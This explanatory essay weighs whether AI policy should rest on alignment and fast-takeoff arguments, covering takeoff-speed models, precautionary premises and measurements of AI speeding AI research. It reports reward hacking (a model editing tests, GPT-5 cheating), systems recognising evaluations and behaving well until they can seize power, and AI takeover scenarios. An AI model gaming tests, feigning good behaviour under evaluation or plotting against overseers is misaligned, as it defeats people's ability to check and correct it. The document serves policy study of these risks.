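# Should AI policy rest on arguments about alignment and fast takeoff?

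## What the dispute is about

The dispute is about whether governments should restrict the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) now because of what it might soon become. Legislators wrote much of safety law after people had been hurt, such as rules for cars after crashes and rules for medicines after poisonings. The restrictions in this dispute would come before the injuries they are meant to prevent, and some would apply to systems that nobody has built yet.

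The question is under debate in the United States. In early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The speech had no legal effect, since only the president can declare such an emergency. But *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Sanders will try again in January with a Senate majority behind him. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) describes a political strategy built around human survival. In a Politico poll cited in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026), about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

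Senator Sanders acknowledged that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry." That is the reasoning behind a precautionary rule, which a government imposes before anyone has shown harm because waiting for proof could mean acting too late. A ban on superintelligence would be purely precautionary, since superintelligence does not exist yet and so cannot have harmed anyone.

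### The basic terms

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, though not necessarily out of hostility. For example, a programmer might ask a model to repair some software until it passes its tests, and the model might edit the tests instead, leaving the software broken. Similar behaviour is well documented. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, and an automated review of the model's written reasoning found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Cheating on a test does little damage, but people who want strict rules worry that the same gap between what people ask for and what a system pursues could persist in systems too capable for anyone to correct.

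Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost every intellectual task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. A superintelligence would also surpass the best virologists, trial lawyers and, most importantly for the argument, AI researchers.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. Campaigners for a ban now rely on this passage, but Good opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

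Good's mechanism is now called recursive self-improvement. AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Partial versions already exist. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, it described the model as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) quote that line in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey of the field for RAND, an American research organisation. (Language models drafted most of the survey's text, and the human authors directed and checked it.) The researchers put the threshold of concern much higher, at AI that automates all or nearly all of the research. A tool that makes engineers faster is still far from replacing them, and nobody can yet say with confidence how much acceleration to expect at the stages in between.

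Takeoff is the transition from AI at about human level, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), to AI far beyond it. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months to years, and slow if it lasts decades to centuries. The length of the takeoff affects which responses are feasible, as *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, points out. A legislature can pass an emergency law within three days, but in a fast takeoff it would have hardly any time left to enforce it. Over several decades, it could pass a law, watch the results and amend it.

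Bostrom's middle category of takeoff speed groups four months with four years, although a government can do a fair amount in four years and much less in four months. For policy, it is more useful to split that category between months and years. A fast takeoff here means one that lasts months or less, which is too short for anyone to write and enforce laws while it happens. A gradual takeoff lasts years or decades and has intermediate stages that outsiders can see.

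Diffusion is the spread of a technology into real use by people, firms and governments, as distinct from its invention. It can be very slow. Sarma and colleagues recount that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Diffusion can also look very quick, as when ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Opening an account is a much smaller step than rebuilding a factory around a new source of power, though people often quote one of these figures against the other.

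The difference between invention and diffusion matters for regulators because some AI systems could do harm before they are widely adopted. An AI accountant has little effect on employment until firms buy it, connect it to their records and decide who is liable for its mistakes, but a model that could break into power grids might do damage from the laboratory that trained it. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to base safety and security measures on what AI systems can do, and labour policy on their economic effects, which give more time to observe and adjust.

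### When, how fast and how smoothly

Three questions about the future of AI are easy to confuse. The first is when advanced AI will arrive (timelines). The second is how fast AI will improve after that (takeoff speed). The third is whether capabilities will rise smoothly or in sudden jumps (continuity). The textbook of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, treats these questions separately, and an answer to one settles little about the others.

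According to Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast on the public website Metaculus for when AGI will arrive moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 by early 2026. The site's criteria for AGI are less demanding than many definitions. The change concerns only AGI's arrival date, so someone who accepts it can still believe that superintelligence would follow in a week, in thirty years, or never.

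Continuous progress can be fast, but intuition most often goes wrong here because smooth progress sounds slow. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, finds that this horizon grows about tenfold a year. Spread evenly, that is about 21 per cent a month, so no single month would seem to bring a sudden jump. Yet at that rate, if the best model can manage a one-hour task this January, the best model next January can manage a ten-hour task, and the best model a year later can manage a hundred-hour task, which is two and a half working weeks.

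AI progress can be continuous and still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest. Each point is barely higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but you still would not want to ski down it. The post discusses a forecasting model by the researcher Tom Davidson. He predicted about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. A parliament that took up the matter when AI could first do a fifth of the work would have roughly four years before AI became significantly superhuman, and only the last of those years would come after AI could do every human job.

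Takeoff could be short even if it begins far in the future and progress is perfectly smooth. A commenter on *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, gives an example in which simply training larger models is enough to reach superintelligence. Reaching it takes 10<sup>34</sup> arithmetic operations, while the first AI able to transform the economy takes about a third as many. Both numbers are enormous, so both systems might be a long way off. But a developer who could afford the smaller training run could afford the larger one about a year later.

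The post complains that many specialists say "slow takeoff" when they mean a smooth one, and its author fears that policymakers will conclude they have plenty of time. The fear is reasonable, because even a "slow" takeoff could be very fast. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped to popularise the term, defined it in 2018 as a takeoff in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, far more than the world economy has ever sustained. Christiano's definition measures economic output while Bostrom's measures capability, so a burst of progress inside a laboratory could meet Bostrom's definition of a takeoff well before it affected the economy. Another commenter on the post notes that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another, and recommends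 naming a start point, an end point and the time between them. Claims about takeoff that omit these are hard to test and a poor basis for a statute.

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra thinks that takeoff speed now divides people on policy more than anything else. Ten years ago they argued about whether AGI was a century away. Today, Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, even people relatively sceptical of extinction risk often expect AGI within five or ten years, but many of them seem to expect a very long wait before AI transforms the physical world. To bring out the difference, Cotra suggests imagining that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, then asking how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring.

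People who believe in a classic fast takeoff expect centuries' worth of progress once AI has spent some months improving itself. Those who expect what specialists call a slow takeoff think AI must also automate the physical side of its own production, so the world will take years to become unrecognisable. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect AI to speed up research modestly, or only to keep it from slowing down. Part of the disagreement is over what "AGI" means. Cotra notes that people with the shortest timelines tend to have a milder form of AGI in mind, which makes the time from AGI to superintelligence look longer than it otherwise would.

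### The main positions

Cotra's account describes the dispute among forecasters well, but it applies less well to people whose objections have little to do with forecasting, and they make up a good part of the policy debate.

Those who want a ban or a pause think that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on the issue for two decades, states in *The Problem* that it expects human extinction if somebody does. A 2023 open letter made a milder demand, for a six-month pause. Advocates of pacing would deliberately slow the improvement of the most capable models without stopping it. Planned Obsolescence argues that it would be worth having a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before dealing with the technology of 2200.

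A different camp expects AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. It takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Its best-known opponents are the forecasters who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they trace the disagreement to recursive self-improvement. They expected it to begin within two to ten years and to make irrelevant the normal-technology camp's estimates of what AI cannot do.

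Other people want little regulation of AI because they think rules delay useful products, shelter large firms from small competitors and give an advantage to rival countries. Some critics would rather focus on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination in automated decisions. They dislike the label "near-term" for these problems, since bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future and the label can make concern about them sound short-sighted.

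These positions overlap. A person can expect AGI in two years and still expect offices and hospitals to take twenty years to adopt it. Someone who works on discrimination may also favour a pause.

### What "misguided" can mean

Critics who say it is misguided to base AI policy on arguments about alignment and fast takeoff may have any of three objections. The simplest is that the premises are false, because AI will not improve that quickly or developers will manage to align it. Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, or experiments on whether training removes deceptive behaviour, can strengthen or weaken this objection.

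A critic can also accept that the premises may be true but argue that they are too uncertain to base law on. Suppose the chance of a fast takeoff is one in ten. The critic can ask which official would have to establish that figure before closing a laboratory, and what evidence a court could use to review the decision. Better measurements help, but the disagreement is largely about how much proof a state needs before it restricts people, which lawyers and philosophers were debating long before AI existed.

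Another objection is that acting on the premises does harm even if they are correct. The scientist Michael Nielsen, who takes the danger of extinction seriously, makes a version of this objection in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He argues that much work on alignment, however well intentioned, speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities. For Nielsen, the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, along with the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, and a system that obeys people could confer that power as readily as one that doesn't. If this is right, a law that let companies build any system they could show to be aligned would permit the danger it should prevent.

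Sanders concedes that the fears may be misplaced but asks for action anyway, on the grounds that it is better to be "safe than sorry." This answers the objection that the risks are uncertain, but not the objection that restrictions could do harm, because it assumes that restriction is the safe choice. A pause would also harm people if it held back a medical treatment or moved the leading laboratories to a country with weaker rules.

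## The argument for precautionary rules, premise by premise

Most arguments for precautionary rules on AI rest on the same five claims, though few advocates number them:

1. Speed: AI may soon improve very quickly.
2. Harm: a sufficiently capable system could cause catastrophic, irreversible harm in the world.
3. Alignment: nobody can yet reliably align such a system.
4. Warning: governments would not have time to respond once the danger was plain.
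5. Rules: rules made in advance would reduce the risk at an acceptable cost.

Advocates conclude that governments should make such rules now.

The first four premises describe a danger, while the fifth is about legislation. Someone could fully believe in the danger and still vote against every bill meant to reduce it, because they thought the bills wouldn't work or would cost too much.

None of the premises has to be certain to justify precaution, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. But doubts accumulate when a conclusion depends on several claims. If each of the first four premises has a 70 per cent chance of being true, given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true is about 24 per cent (0.7⁴). That could still justify an expensive precaution against extinction, but many advocates are far more confident. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers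 to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI leads to everyone's death at about 50 per cent. The research leaders of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments step in aggressively and soon. Reaching 90 per cent by multiplying four premises requires about 97 per cent confidence in each. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, would reject this calculation, because he thinks most of the danger remains even if AI improves slowly.

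### What each premise contributes

The speed premise, which covers both timelines and takeoff speed, makes the case for rules urgent. If advanced AI were forty years away, legislators could spend thirty of them studying it, even if takeoff would last only a week. If it were two years away but takeoff would last twenty years, they could start with light rules and tighten them as they learned. Without the speed premise, there may still be a case for rules, but less reason to make them strict or to adopt them now.

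Regulators made flying safe largely by investigating crashes. This works because people survive to investigate each crash and improve other aircraft. The harm premise is the reason for not regulating AI the same way. Without it, recalls, lawsuits and fines would be enough. Whether the harm is irreversible matters more than its size, because a country could survive a wave of AI-assisted fraud that cost billions and then pass a law in response.

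To cause harm, a superintelligence would also have to act in the world, and thinking quickly doesn't guarantee acting quickly. MIRI asks readers to picture a superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, so that each week gives them about two hundred years of thought. MIRI concedes that they could not develop technology ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time. It expects them to get around much of this delay as designers of space probes do, by planning carefully and running simulations in place of repeated trials. Nobody knows how much of the delay this would remove. The harm premise depends on this approach working for any attack that needs new physical technology, but much less for an attack on computer networks.

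The alignment premise explains how a disaster that nobody wanted could happen. If that premise were false, a careful developer could build a superintelligence safely, and policy could focus on who may use it and for what. Some advocates would go further than saying that alignment is unsolved and say that it can never be fully solved. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion piece that calls for a global pause, reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy expects only probabilistic solutions to alignment, never a guarantee. If he is right, a pause "until alignment is solved" would never end, and governments would instead have to decide how much risk to accept.

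The warning premise rules out waiting for clear evidence before acting, which many governments would prefer to do. It can hold or fail independently of the speed premise. A government that already has emergency powers might manage to respond even to a fast takeoff, while one facing a slow takeoff might still run out of time because its officials could not agree on what the evidence meant. MIRI adds that shutting AI down will cost more as economies come to depend on it, and that a cautious laboratory that halts does nothing to stop an incautious one.

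Recent events give some support to both sides. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, recounts that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. By late June, the Trump administration had set up voluntary pre-release reviews of models by executive order and had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. The government had therefore acted within three months of learning about a dangerous capability. But it had not passed a new law, and Anthropic itself had recognised the danger and held the model back.

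The rules premise has two halves, that a law would be effective and that its burden would be justified, and the law is a mistake if either fails. Anthropic's own position depends on the first half. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes the company as saying that slowing AI down "would likely be a good thing", but only if it were possible to do so effectively. The burden varies from rule to rule. A duty to report dangerous incidents imposes little, so a modest belief in the other premises can justify it, while a worldwide ban imposes far more and needs much more confidence.

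### How the strongest advocates put it

MIRI's *The Problem* states the harm and alignment premises outright and spends most of its length on them. Developers "grow" a modern AI system by adjusting an enormous set of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing it line by line. MIRI argues that this shapes what the system does without settling what it pursues. A trainer can teach a tiger not to eat people without making it care whether they live. MIRI considers tests a weak remedy because a capable system could recognise a test and behave well until it had a real chance to seize power.

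MIRI also states the warning premise. It considers a "wait and see" approach probably not survivable, because nobody can predict where the point of no return lies. MIRI is less clear about speed. In its essay, it describes AI speeding up its own improvement and points out that the program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about Go to far surpassing every human player in three days. But it doesn't say how long the whole takeoff would last, and a board game with fixed rules is a poor guide to that.

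The downsides of precautionary rules get the least attention. MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" for frontier AI and to halt progress towards superintelligence worldwide. It calls this "a large ask", yet gives no estimate of what the world would lose through delayed medicines or slower growth. The omission makes sense on MIRI's figures, since almost any loss is acceptable if the alternative is a 90 per cent chance of extinction. For a reader who puts the chance at 2 per cent, though, that estimate is the main thing missing from the argument.

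Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban. Miotti's September 2026 TIME article, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, rests on the warning premise: "Instead of waiting for another warning shot, governments need to act now". A critic could object to the word "another", because if warning shots keep coming, governments could act on the next one. An advocate can answer that every warning so far has come from a system too weak to do irreparable damage, and that nobody can promise another warning before a system strong enough to do such damage arrives.

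The treaty article from June makes the fuller case. Miotti states the alignment premise without qualification, with "no technical solution in sight", and the harm premise almost as strongly. The speed premise is mostly implicit. Miotti writes that AI's capabilities are growing much faster than research into controlling it, which could be true in a takeoff of any length. In an earlier TIME article, *The AI Ban We Need* (2025), Miotti cites many experts who expect superintelligence within five years, but that is a claim about timelines rather than takeoff speed.

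Miotti's reason for haste is also different from MIRI's. A ban would be fairly easy to monitor today, because one Taiwanese company makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and data centres are visible from satellites. As algorithms and chips improve, the resources needed to build superintelligence could shrink until nobody could monitor them. This deadline would apply even if AI never did any AI research. As for what a ban would sacrifice, Miotti argues that no country has an interest in anyone building a technology that could overpower every government. That is persuasive if the harm and alignment premises are true, but it leaves out the useful systems that a badly drafted ban might also prohibit. Lord Hunt, a former British minister, responds to that worry in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He argues that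 targeted rules on the most powerful models would let beneficial uses flourish without sacrificing growth.

*The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* argues for a ban without mentioning takeoff. Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, wrote it in 2026 as a guest commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. Browne recalls that before the first nuclear test, some scientists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, found this extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne argues that scientists have done nothing comparable for superintelligence, and that the leading ones warn that they see no way to control it. A sceptic can reply that nobody has calculated that the risk is high, either, but Browne's point is that the burden of proof lies with the people who want to build superintelligence, so they should do the calculation.

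Advocates who accept the same danger can also choose a different rule. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence, but they think people can delay it long enough for the world to prepare.

### Four cases

The speed and alignment premises can each be true or false, which gives four cases. Alignment is "hard" here if methods that work on weaker systems fail on much stronger ones, and "easy" if improved versions of today's methods are enough.

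| Alignment | Takeoff | Main danger | Natural policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Fast | A system that nobody can control gains decisive power before any government acts | Limits or a ban in advance, with the means to shut projects down already in place |
| Hard | Gradual | Developers patch the failures they can see, while hidden ones grow along with society's dependence on AI | Compulsory testing and incident reports, with limits that tighten as capabilities rise |
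| Easy | Fast | Whoever controls the first system gains overwhelming power, or a thief or terrorist gets hold of it | Strong security, outside oversight of developers and agreements between states |
| Easy | Gradual | Crime, job losses, unfair decisions and other harms that build up over years | Ordinary regulation, liability and resilience |

A gradual takeoff might make hard alignment easier without removing the danger. People often assume it would solve the problem, because developers could fix each fault before the next appeared. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defended a more careful version of this idea in the comments on MIRI's essay. He argued that if AI about as good as people at programming and research exists for several years before anything far better, researchers could study misbehaviour in systems too weak to take over, and use those systems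 to help with alignment. He objected that the essay skips these years without mention. Even so, he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35 per cent, which is well below MIRI's estimate but still high.

Yudkowsky replied with a story about a city that raises a dragon. While the dragon is small, its keepers can make mistakes and learn from them. Eventually it is big enough to burn the city, and whatever they learned from the small dragon has to work on the large one the first time. This is true even if the dragon takes ten years to grow instead of a day.

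Shlegeris agreed that the moment would come but disputed that the people overseeing the AI would probably fail. Much depends on whether AI systems start plotting against people at about the same time as they become capable of succeeding. If they start much earlier, developers can catch them and practise. If they start much later, people will have had help from highly capable systems that were not plotting. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky imagined two dozen differences between the safe situation and the dangerous one, of which careful researchers would anticipate all but six. If those six surprises defeated a third of the safeguards, he argued, everyone would die. Another commenter answered that the remaining two thirds might be plenty if each safeguard could stop a disaster alone.

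These figures are illustrations, and no experiment has measured them. But Shlegeris's distinction shows why hard alignment remains dangerous in a gradual takeoff. The extra years help only if failures show up in weaker systems and somebody uses the time to fix them.

Takeoff speed also affects who notices the problem. Shlegeris suggested to MIRI that human-level AI could act as a fire alarm for superintelligence. In a gradual takeoff, misaligned products would annoy or injure ordinary customers long before any could threaten humanity, so companies would pay people to work on alignment. Specialists who worry about extinction could then focus on the problems companies were neglecting. In a fast takeoff, the danger might never look much more obvious than it does today. The people already worried would have to do most of the alignment work, and a government that wanted to act in time would have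 to trust their judgment.

Even a gradual takeoff might not give enough warning, because companies have the strongest reason to fix problems their customers can see. If an AI financial adviser loses people's savings, its maker will hear about it quickly. If it steers them towards slightly worse investments while sounding helpful, they may never find out, and training it to please them could make the problem harder to spot. Tests can only partly make up for the missing complaints. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) argues that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability or goal but not that it lacks one, and that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, says in its *Q&A* (2026) that people might lose control of AI slowly at first and then all at once.

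Suppose that alignment is easy but takeoff is fast. MIRI's nation of tireless scientists would work for whoever gave it orders. One company or government could gain the equivalent of centuries of research within months, while its rivals, courts and voters moved at their usual pace. Misuse would also be a danger. Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, as confirming that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A system that breaks into a network on request may be doing what its user intends, so better alignment with the user would make it a more effective weapon. Good alignment therefore removes one reason for precautionary rules in a fast takeoff, but there would still be little time to respond. The rules would need to govern who controls the system and what they may do with it.

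Nobody knows which of the four cases is coming. The Global Priorities Project, a research group, thought people should push for a slow takeoff where possible, because it would leave much more time for safety work. But it recommended aiming today's safety research mainly at a fast takeoff, in which far fewer people would work on safety and each extra piece of research would therefore count for more. This reasoning only partly applies to law, because an unnecessary ban restricts everyone it covers, while a research paper that turns out not to be needed wastes only some time.

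### Where the critics attack

People who doubt that AI can greatly accelerate its own research dispute the speed premise. The normal-technology camp mainly disputes the harm and warning premises, so it can accept rapid progress in the laboratory. If society takes decades to put AI to serious use, people will have that long to notice and correct what goes wrong.

Optimists about alignment reject the third premise, but they need to be very optimistic to justify rejecting the conclusion. One participant in the discussion of MIRI's essay thought alignment had roughly a 50% chance of going basically fine. That is more hopeful than MIRI's view, but it is still a strong argument for precaution.

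Some critics accept the danger but deny that it is pressing. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argues that policymakers should spend most of their effort on more urgent AI risks, but concedes that safety measures will become necessary as AI approaches human intelligence. That position depends on governments recognising the approach in time, so it disputes the warning premise. Critics who focus on discrimination or other existing harms may also object to the priorities without disputing any of the premises. Those who distrust forecasts can argue that a premise is too uncertain to support a law without calling it false.

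Opponents of regulation mostly attack the rules premise. In November 2026, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* objected that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the senator's bill would prohibit. Other critics oppose delay on safety grounds. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case that time during a takeoff is worth more than time before it, and that a slow takeoff is more likely if advanced AI arrives soon. If so, a pause today could make things worse. For example, chips might keep getting cheaper during the pause, letting developers build far larger systems as soon as it ended.

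Enforcement also has drawbacks. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a companion site. Its page *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?* argues that a ban would add little to state power because governments already prohibit dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons. But another page, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, accepts that countries backing a ban might have to use military force against a country that defied it, and considers the possibility of war. Someone could accept the other four premises and still be unwilling to risk a war between nuclear powers.

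## How fast AI could improve AI, in theory and in measurements

The main reason to believe the speed premise is the recursive self-improvement loop. The loop could speed up, continue at a steady pace, or gradually stop, and economists have a short equation that distinguishes these cases. Since August 2026, measurements have also been available from inside companies where part of the loop is already running.

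### The growth model

Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given stock of chips. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The model starts when AI can do all of the research, and it holds computing power constant to isolate the effect of better software.

Twice as many researchers won't make discoveries twice as fast, because some repeat each other's work and others wait for the same machines. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the extra effort helps. Doubling the researchers multiplies the pace of research by 2<sup>λ</sup>, which is about 1.5 if λ is 0.6. Meanwhile, the easy improvements run out. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find. Each doubling of A divides the pace by 2<sup>β</sup>, which is about 1.2 if β is 0.3. Together, these effects give the growth rate of A:

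g = g<sub>0</sub> × A<sup>λ−β</sup>

Here g<sub>0</sub> is the growth rate at the start, when A equals 1. Researchers usually compare λ and β as a ratio, r = λ/β. When r is above 1, growth speeds up as A rises, so each doubling of A comes sooner than the last. When r is exactly 1, doublings come at regular intervals. When r is below 1, growth slows down and doublings come further apart, although A never stops rising.

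Suppose that λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months. That is slightly faster than recent experience. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, puts the yearly gain in training efficiency at roughly threefold, which amounts to a doubling every seven and a half months. A thousandfold gain takes about ten doublings, and the time they need depends on β:

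| β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 19 per cent shorter | 4 weeks | 28 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 7 per cent shorter | 3 months | 45 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | the same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 11 per cent longer | 15 months | 100 months |

Even with an r of 2, the thousandfold gain takes more than two years. The first five doublings take about 21 months and the last five only about seven, so an outside observer would see nearly two years of brisk progress and then a burst too short to pass legislation in. With an r of 1.2, progress still accelerates throughout, but the gain takes almost four years and there is no such burst. An r above 1 therefore means that progress accelerates, but not necessarily suddenly.

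The starting speed matters as much as r, because all the times in the table scale with it. If full automation cut the first doubling to one month, a thousandfold gain would take less than five months with an r of 2 and about 17 months with an r of 0.8, even though progress in the second case would be slowing throughout. An r below 1 rules out an explosion, but it might still leave a government very little time.

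With an r of 2, the equation gives infinite A after 32 months, so it must stop describing real software before then. Software efficiency must have some limit, but nobody knows how far away it is. The equation also leaves out the chips that laboratories keep buying. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010.

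A thousandfold gain in A is also not a thousandfold gain in intelligence. The same paper estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much effective computing power as GPT-2, after adjusting for better algorithms. GPT-2 produced grammatical sentences that meant very little, while GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about law and science. A thousandfold gain is three tenfold increases, or half to three fifths of the five to six that separate GPT-2 from GPT-4. No one knows whether another advance of that size would turn human-level AI into superintelligence.

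### Estimates of r

Past progress gives a rough estimate of r. When a technology improves at a steady rate, the help from extra researchers must be offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In that case, r is the number of times the technology doubled for each doubling of research effort.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used evidence of this kind in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), another Forethought paper, and concluded that r for AI software is probably above 1. In a follow-up the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that full automation would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about 20 per cent that it would produce more than ten. These are informed guesses, since the range for r includes both a loop that fades quickly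 and one far more explosive than any in the table. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) describe the older evidence as imperfect and mixed, referring to a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such a loop would run for long. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he argues that sustained, accelerating self-improvement is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not supplied the strong evidence it needs. One of his objections is that good ideas get harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

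That example supports Thorstad less than it seems to. Research effort rose 18-fold, or a little more than four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times, which gives an r of around 5. Ideas became much harder to find, but the extra researchers more than made up for it. If chips had been able to design chips, the process would have accelerated. We don't know whether software resembles chips in this respect, but rising difficulty alone doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate, because the model already includes it as β.

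Thorstad also objects that performance often grows much more slowly than the resources behind it, and this objection is harder to answer. For example, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in the ratings of chess programs, so A might grow much faster than intelligence. The usual reply is that steady gains add up, as they did in chess, where programs went from losing to amateurs to beating world champions. If A doubles at ever shorter intervals, even performance that rises by a fixed amount per doubling will accelerate. But neither this reply nor the growth model can establish how many doublings separate human-level AI from superintelligence.

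Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, as do many economists. A process with several necessary steps is limited by its slowest step. If people must still do a tenth of AI research at their old speed, the research as a whole becomes only ten times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly.

### Can thinking replace chips?

The bottleneck researchers discuss most is computing power for experiments. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which requires chips. An automated laboratory could have a million brilliant researchers, with most of them waiting for results because it has too few chips.

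How fast AI could improve AI depends heavily on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, a laboratory short of chips can compensate with more thought, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully or learning from small ones. If it is below 1, extra thought achieves almost nothing beyond some point. Whitfill and Wu show that in this case the loop explodes only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. They consider that implausible, because human researchers would then already have been enough to set off an explosion.

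Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and they looked at how far the companies shifted their spending in response. Their estimate was 2.58, which means thinking and computing power can easily replace each other and an intelligence explosion is possible.

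Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate, counting the near-frontier experiments a company could run instead of its raw computing power. Frontier models have grown so much that a realistic test costs far more than it used to, even though each calculation is cheaper. With this change, the elasticity came out at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

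The data are too limited to show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the estimate based on frontier experiments could be badly wrong if that ratio has changed. Their results are too fragile to prove that computing power will or won't prevent a fast takeoff, but they show what people should measure.

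In later models, chips for experiments are only one of several possible obstacles. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds human labour, the chips that run the AI researchers, the chips that train new models, and data. Relieving one shortage may just leave another limiting progress. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better software both makes AI cheaper to run and shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. That model is useful for thinking about the stage before full automation, but it omits shortages of experimental computing by design, so it can't be used to answer the sceptics who consider them decisive.

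### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free in its analysis.

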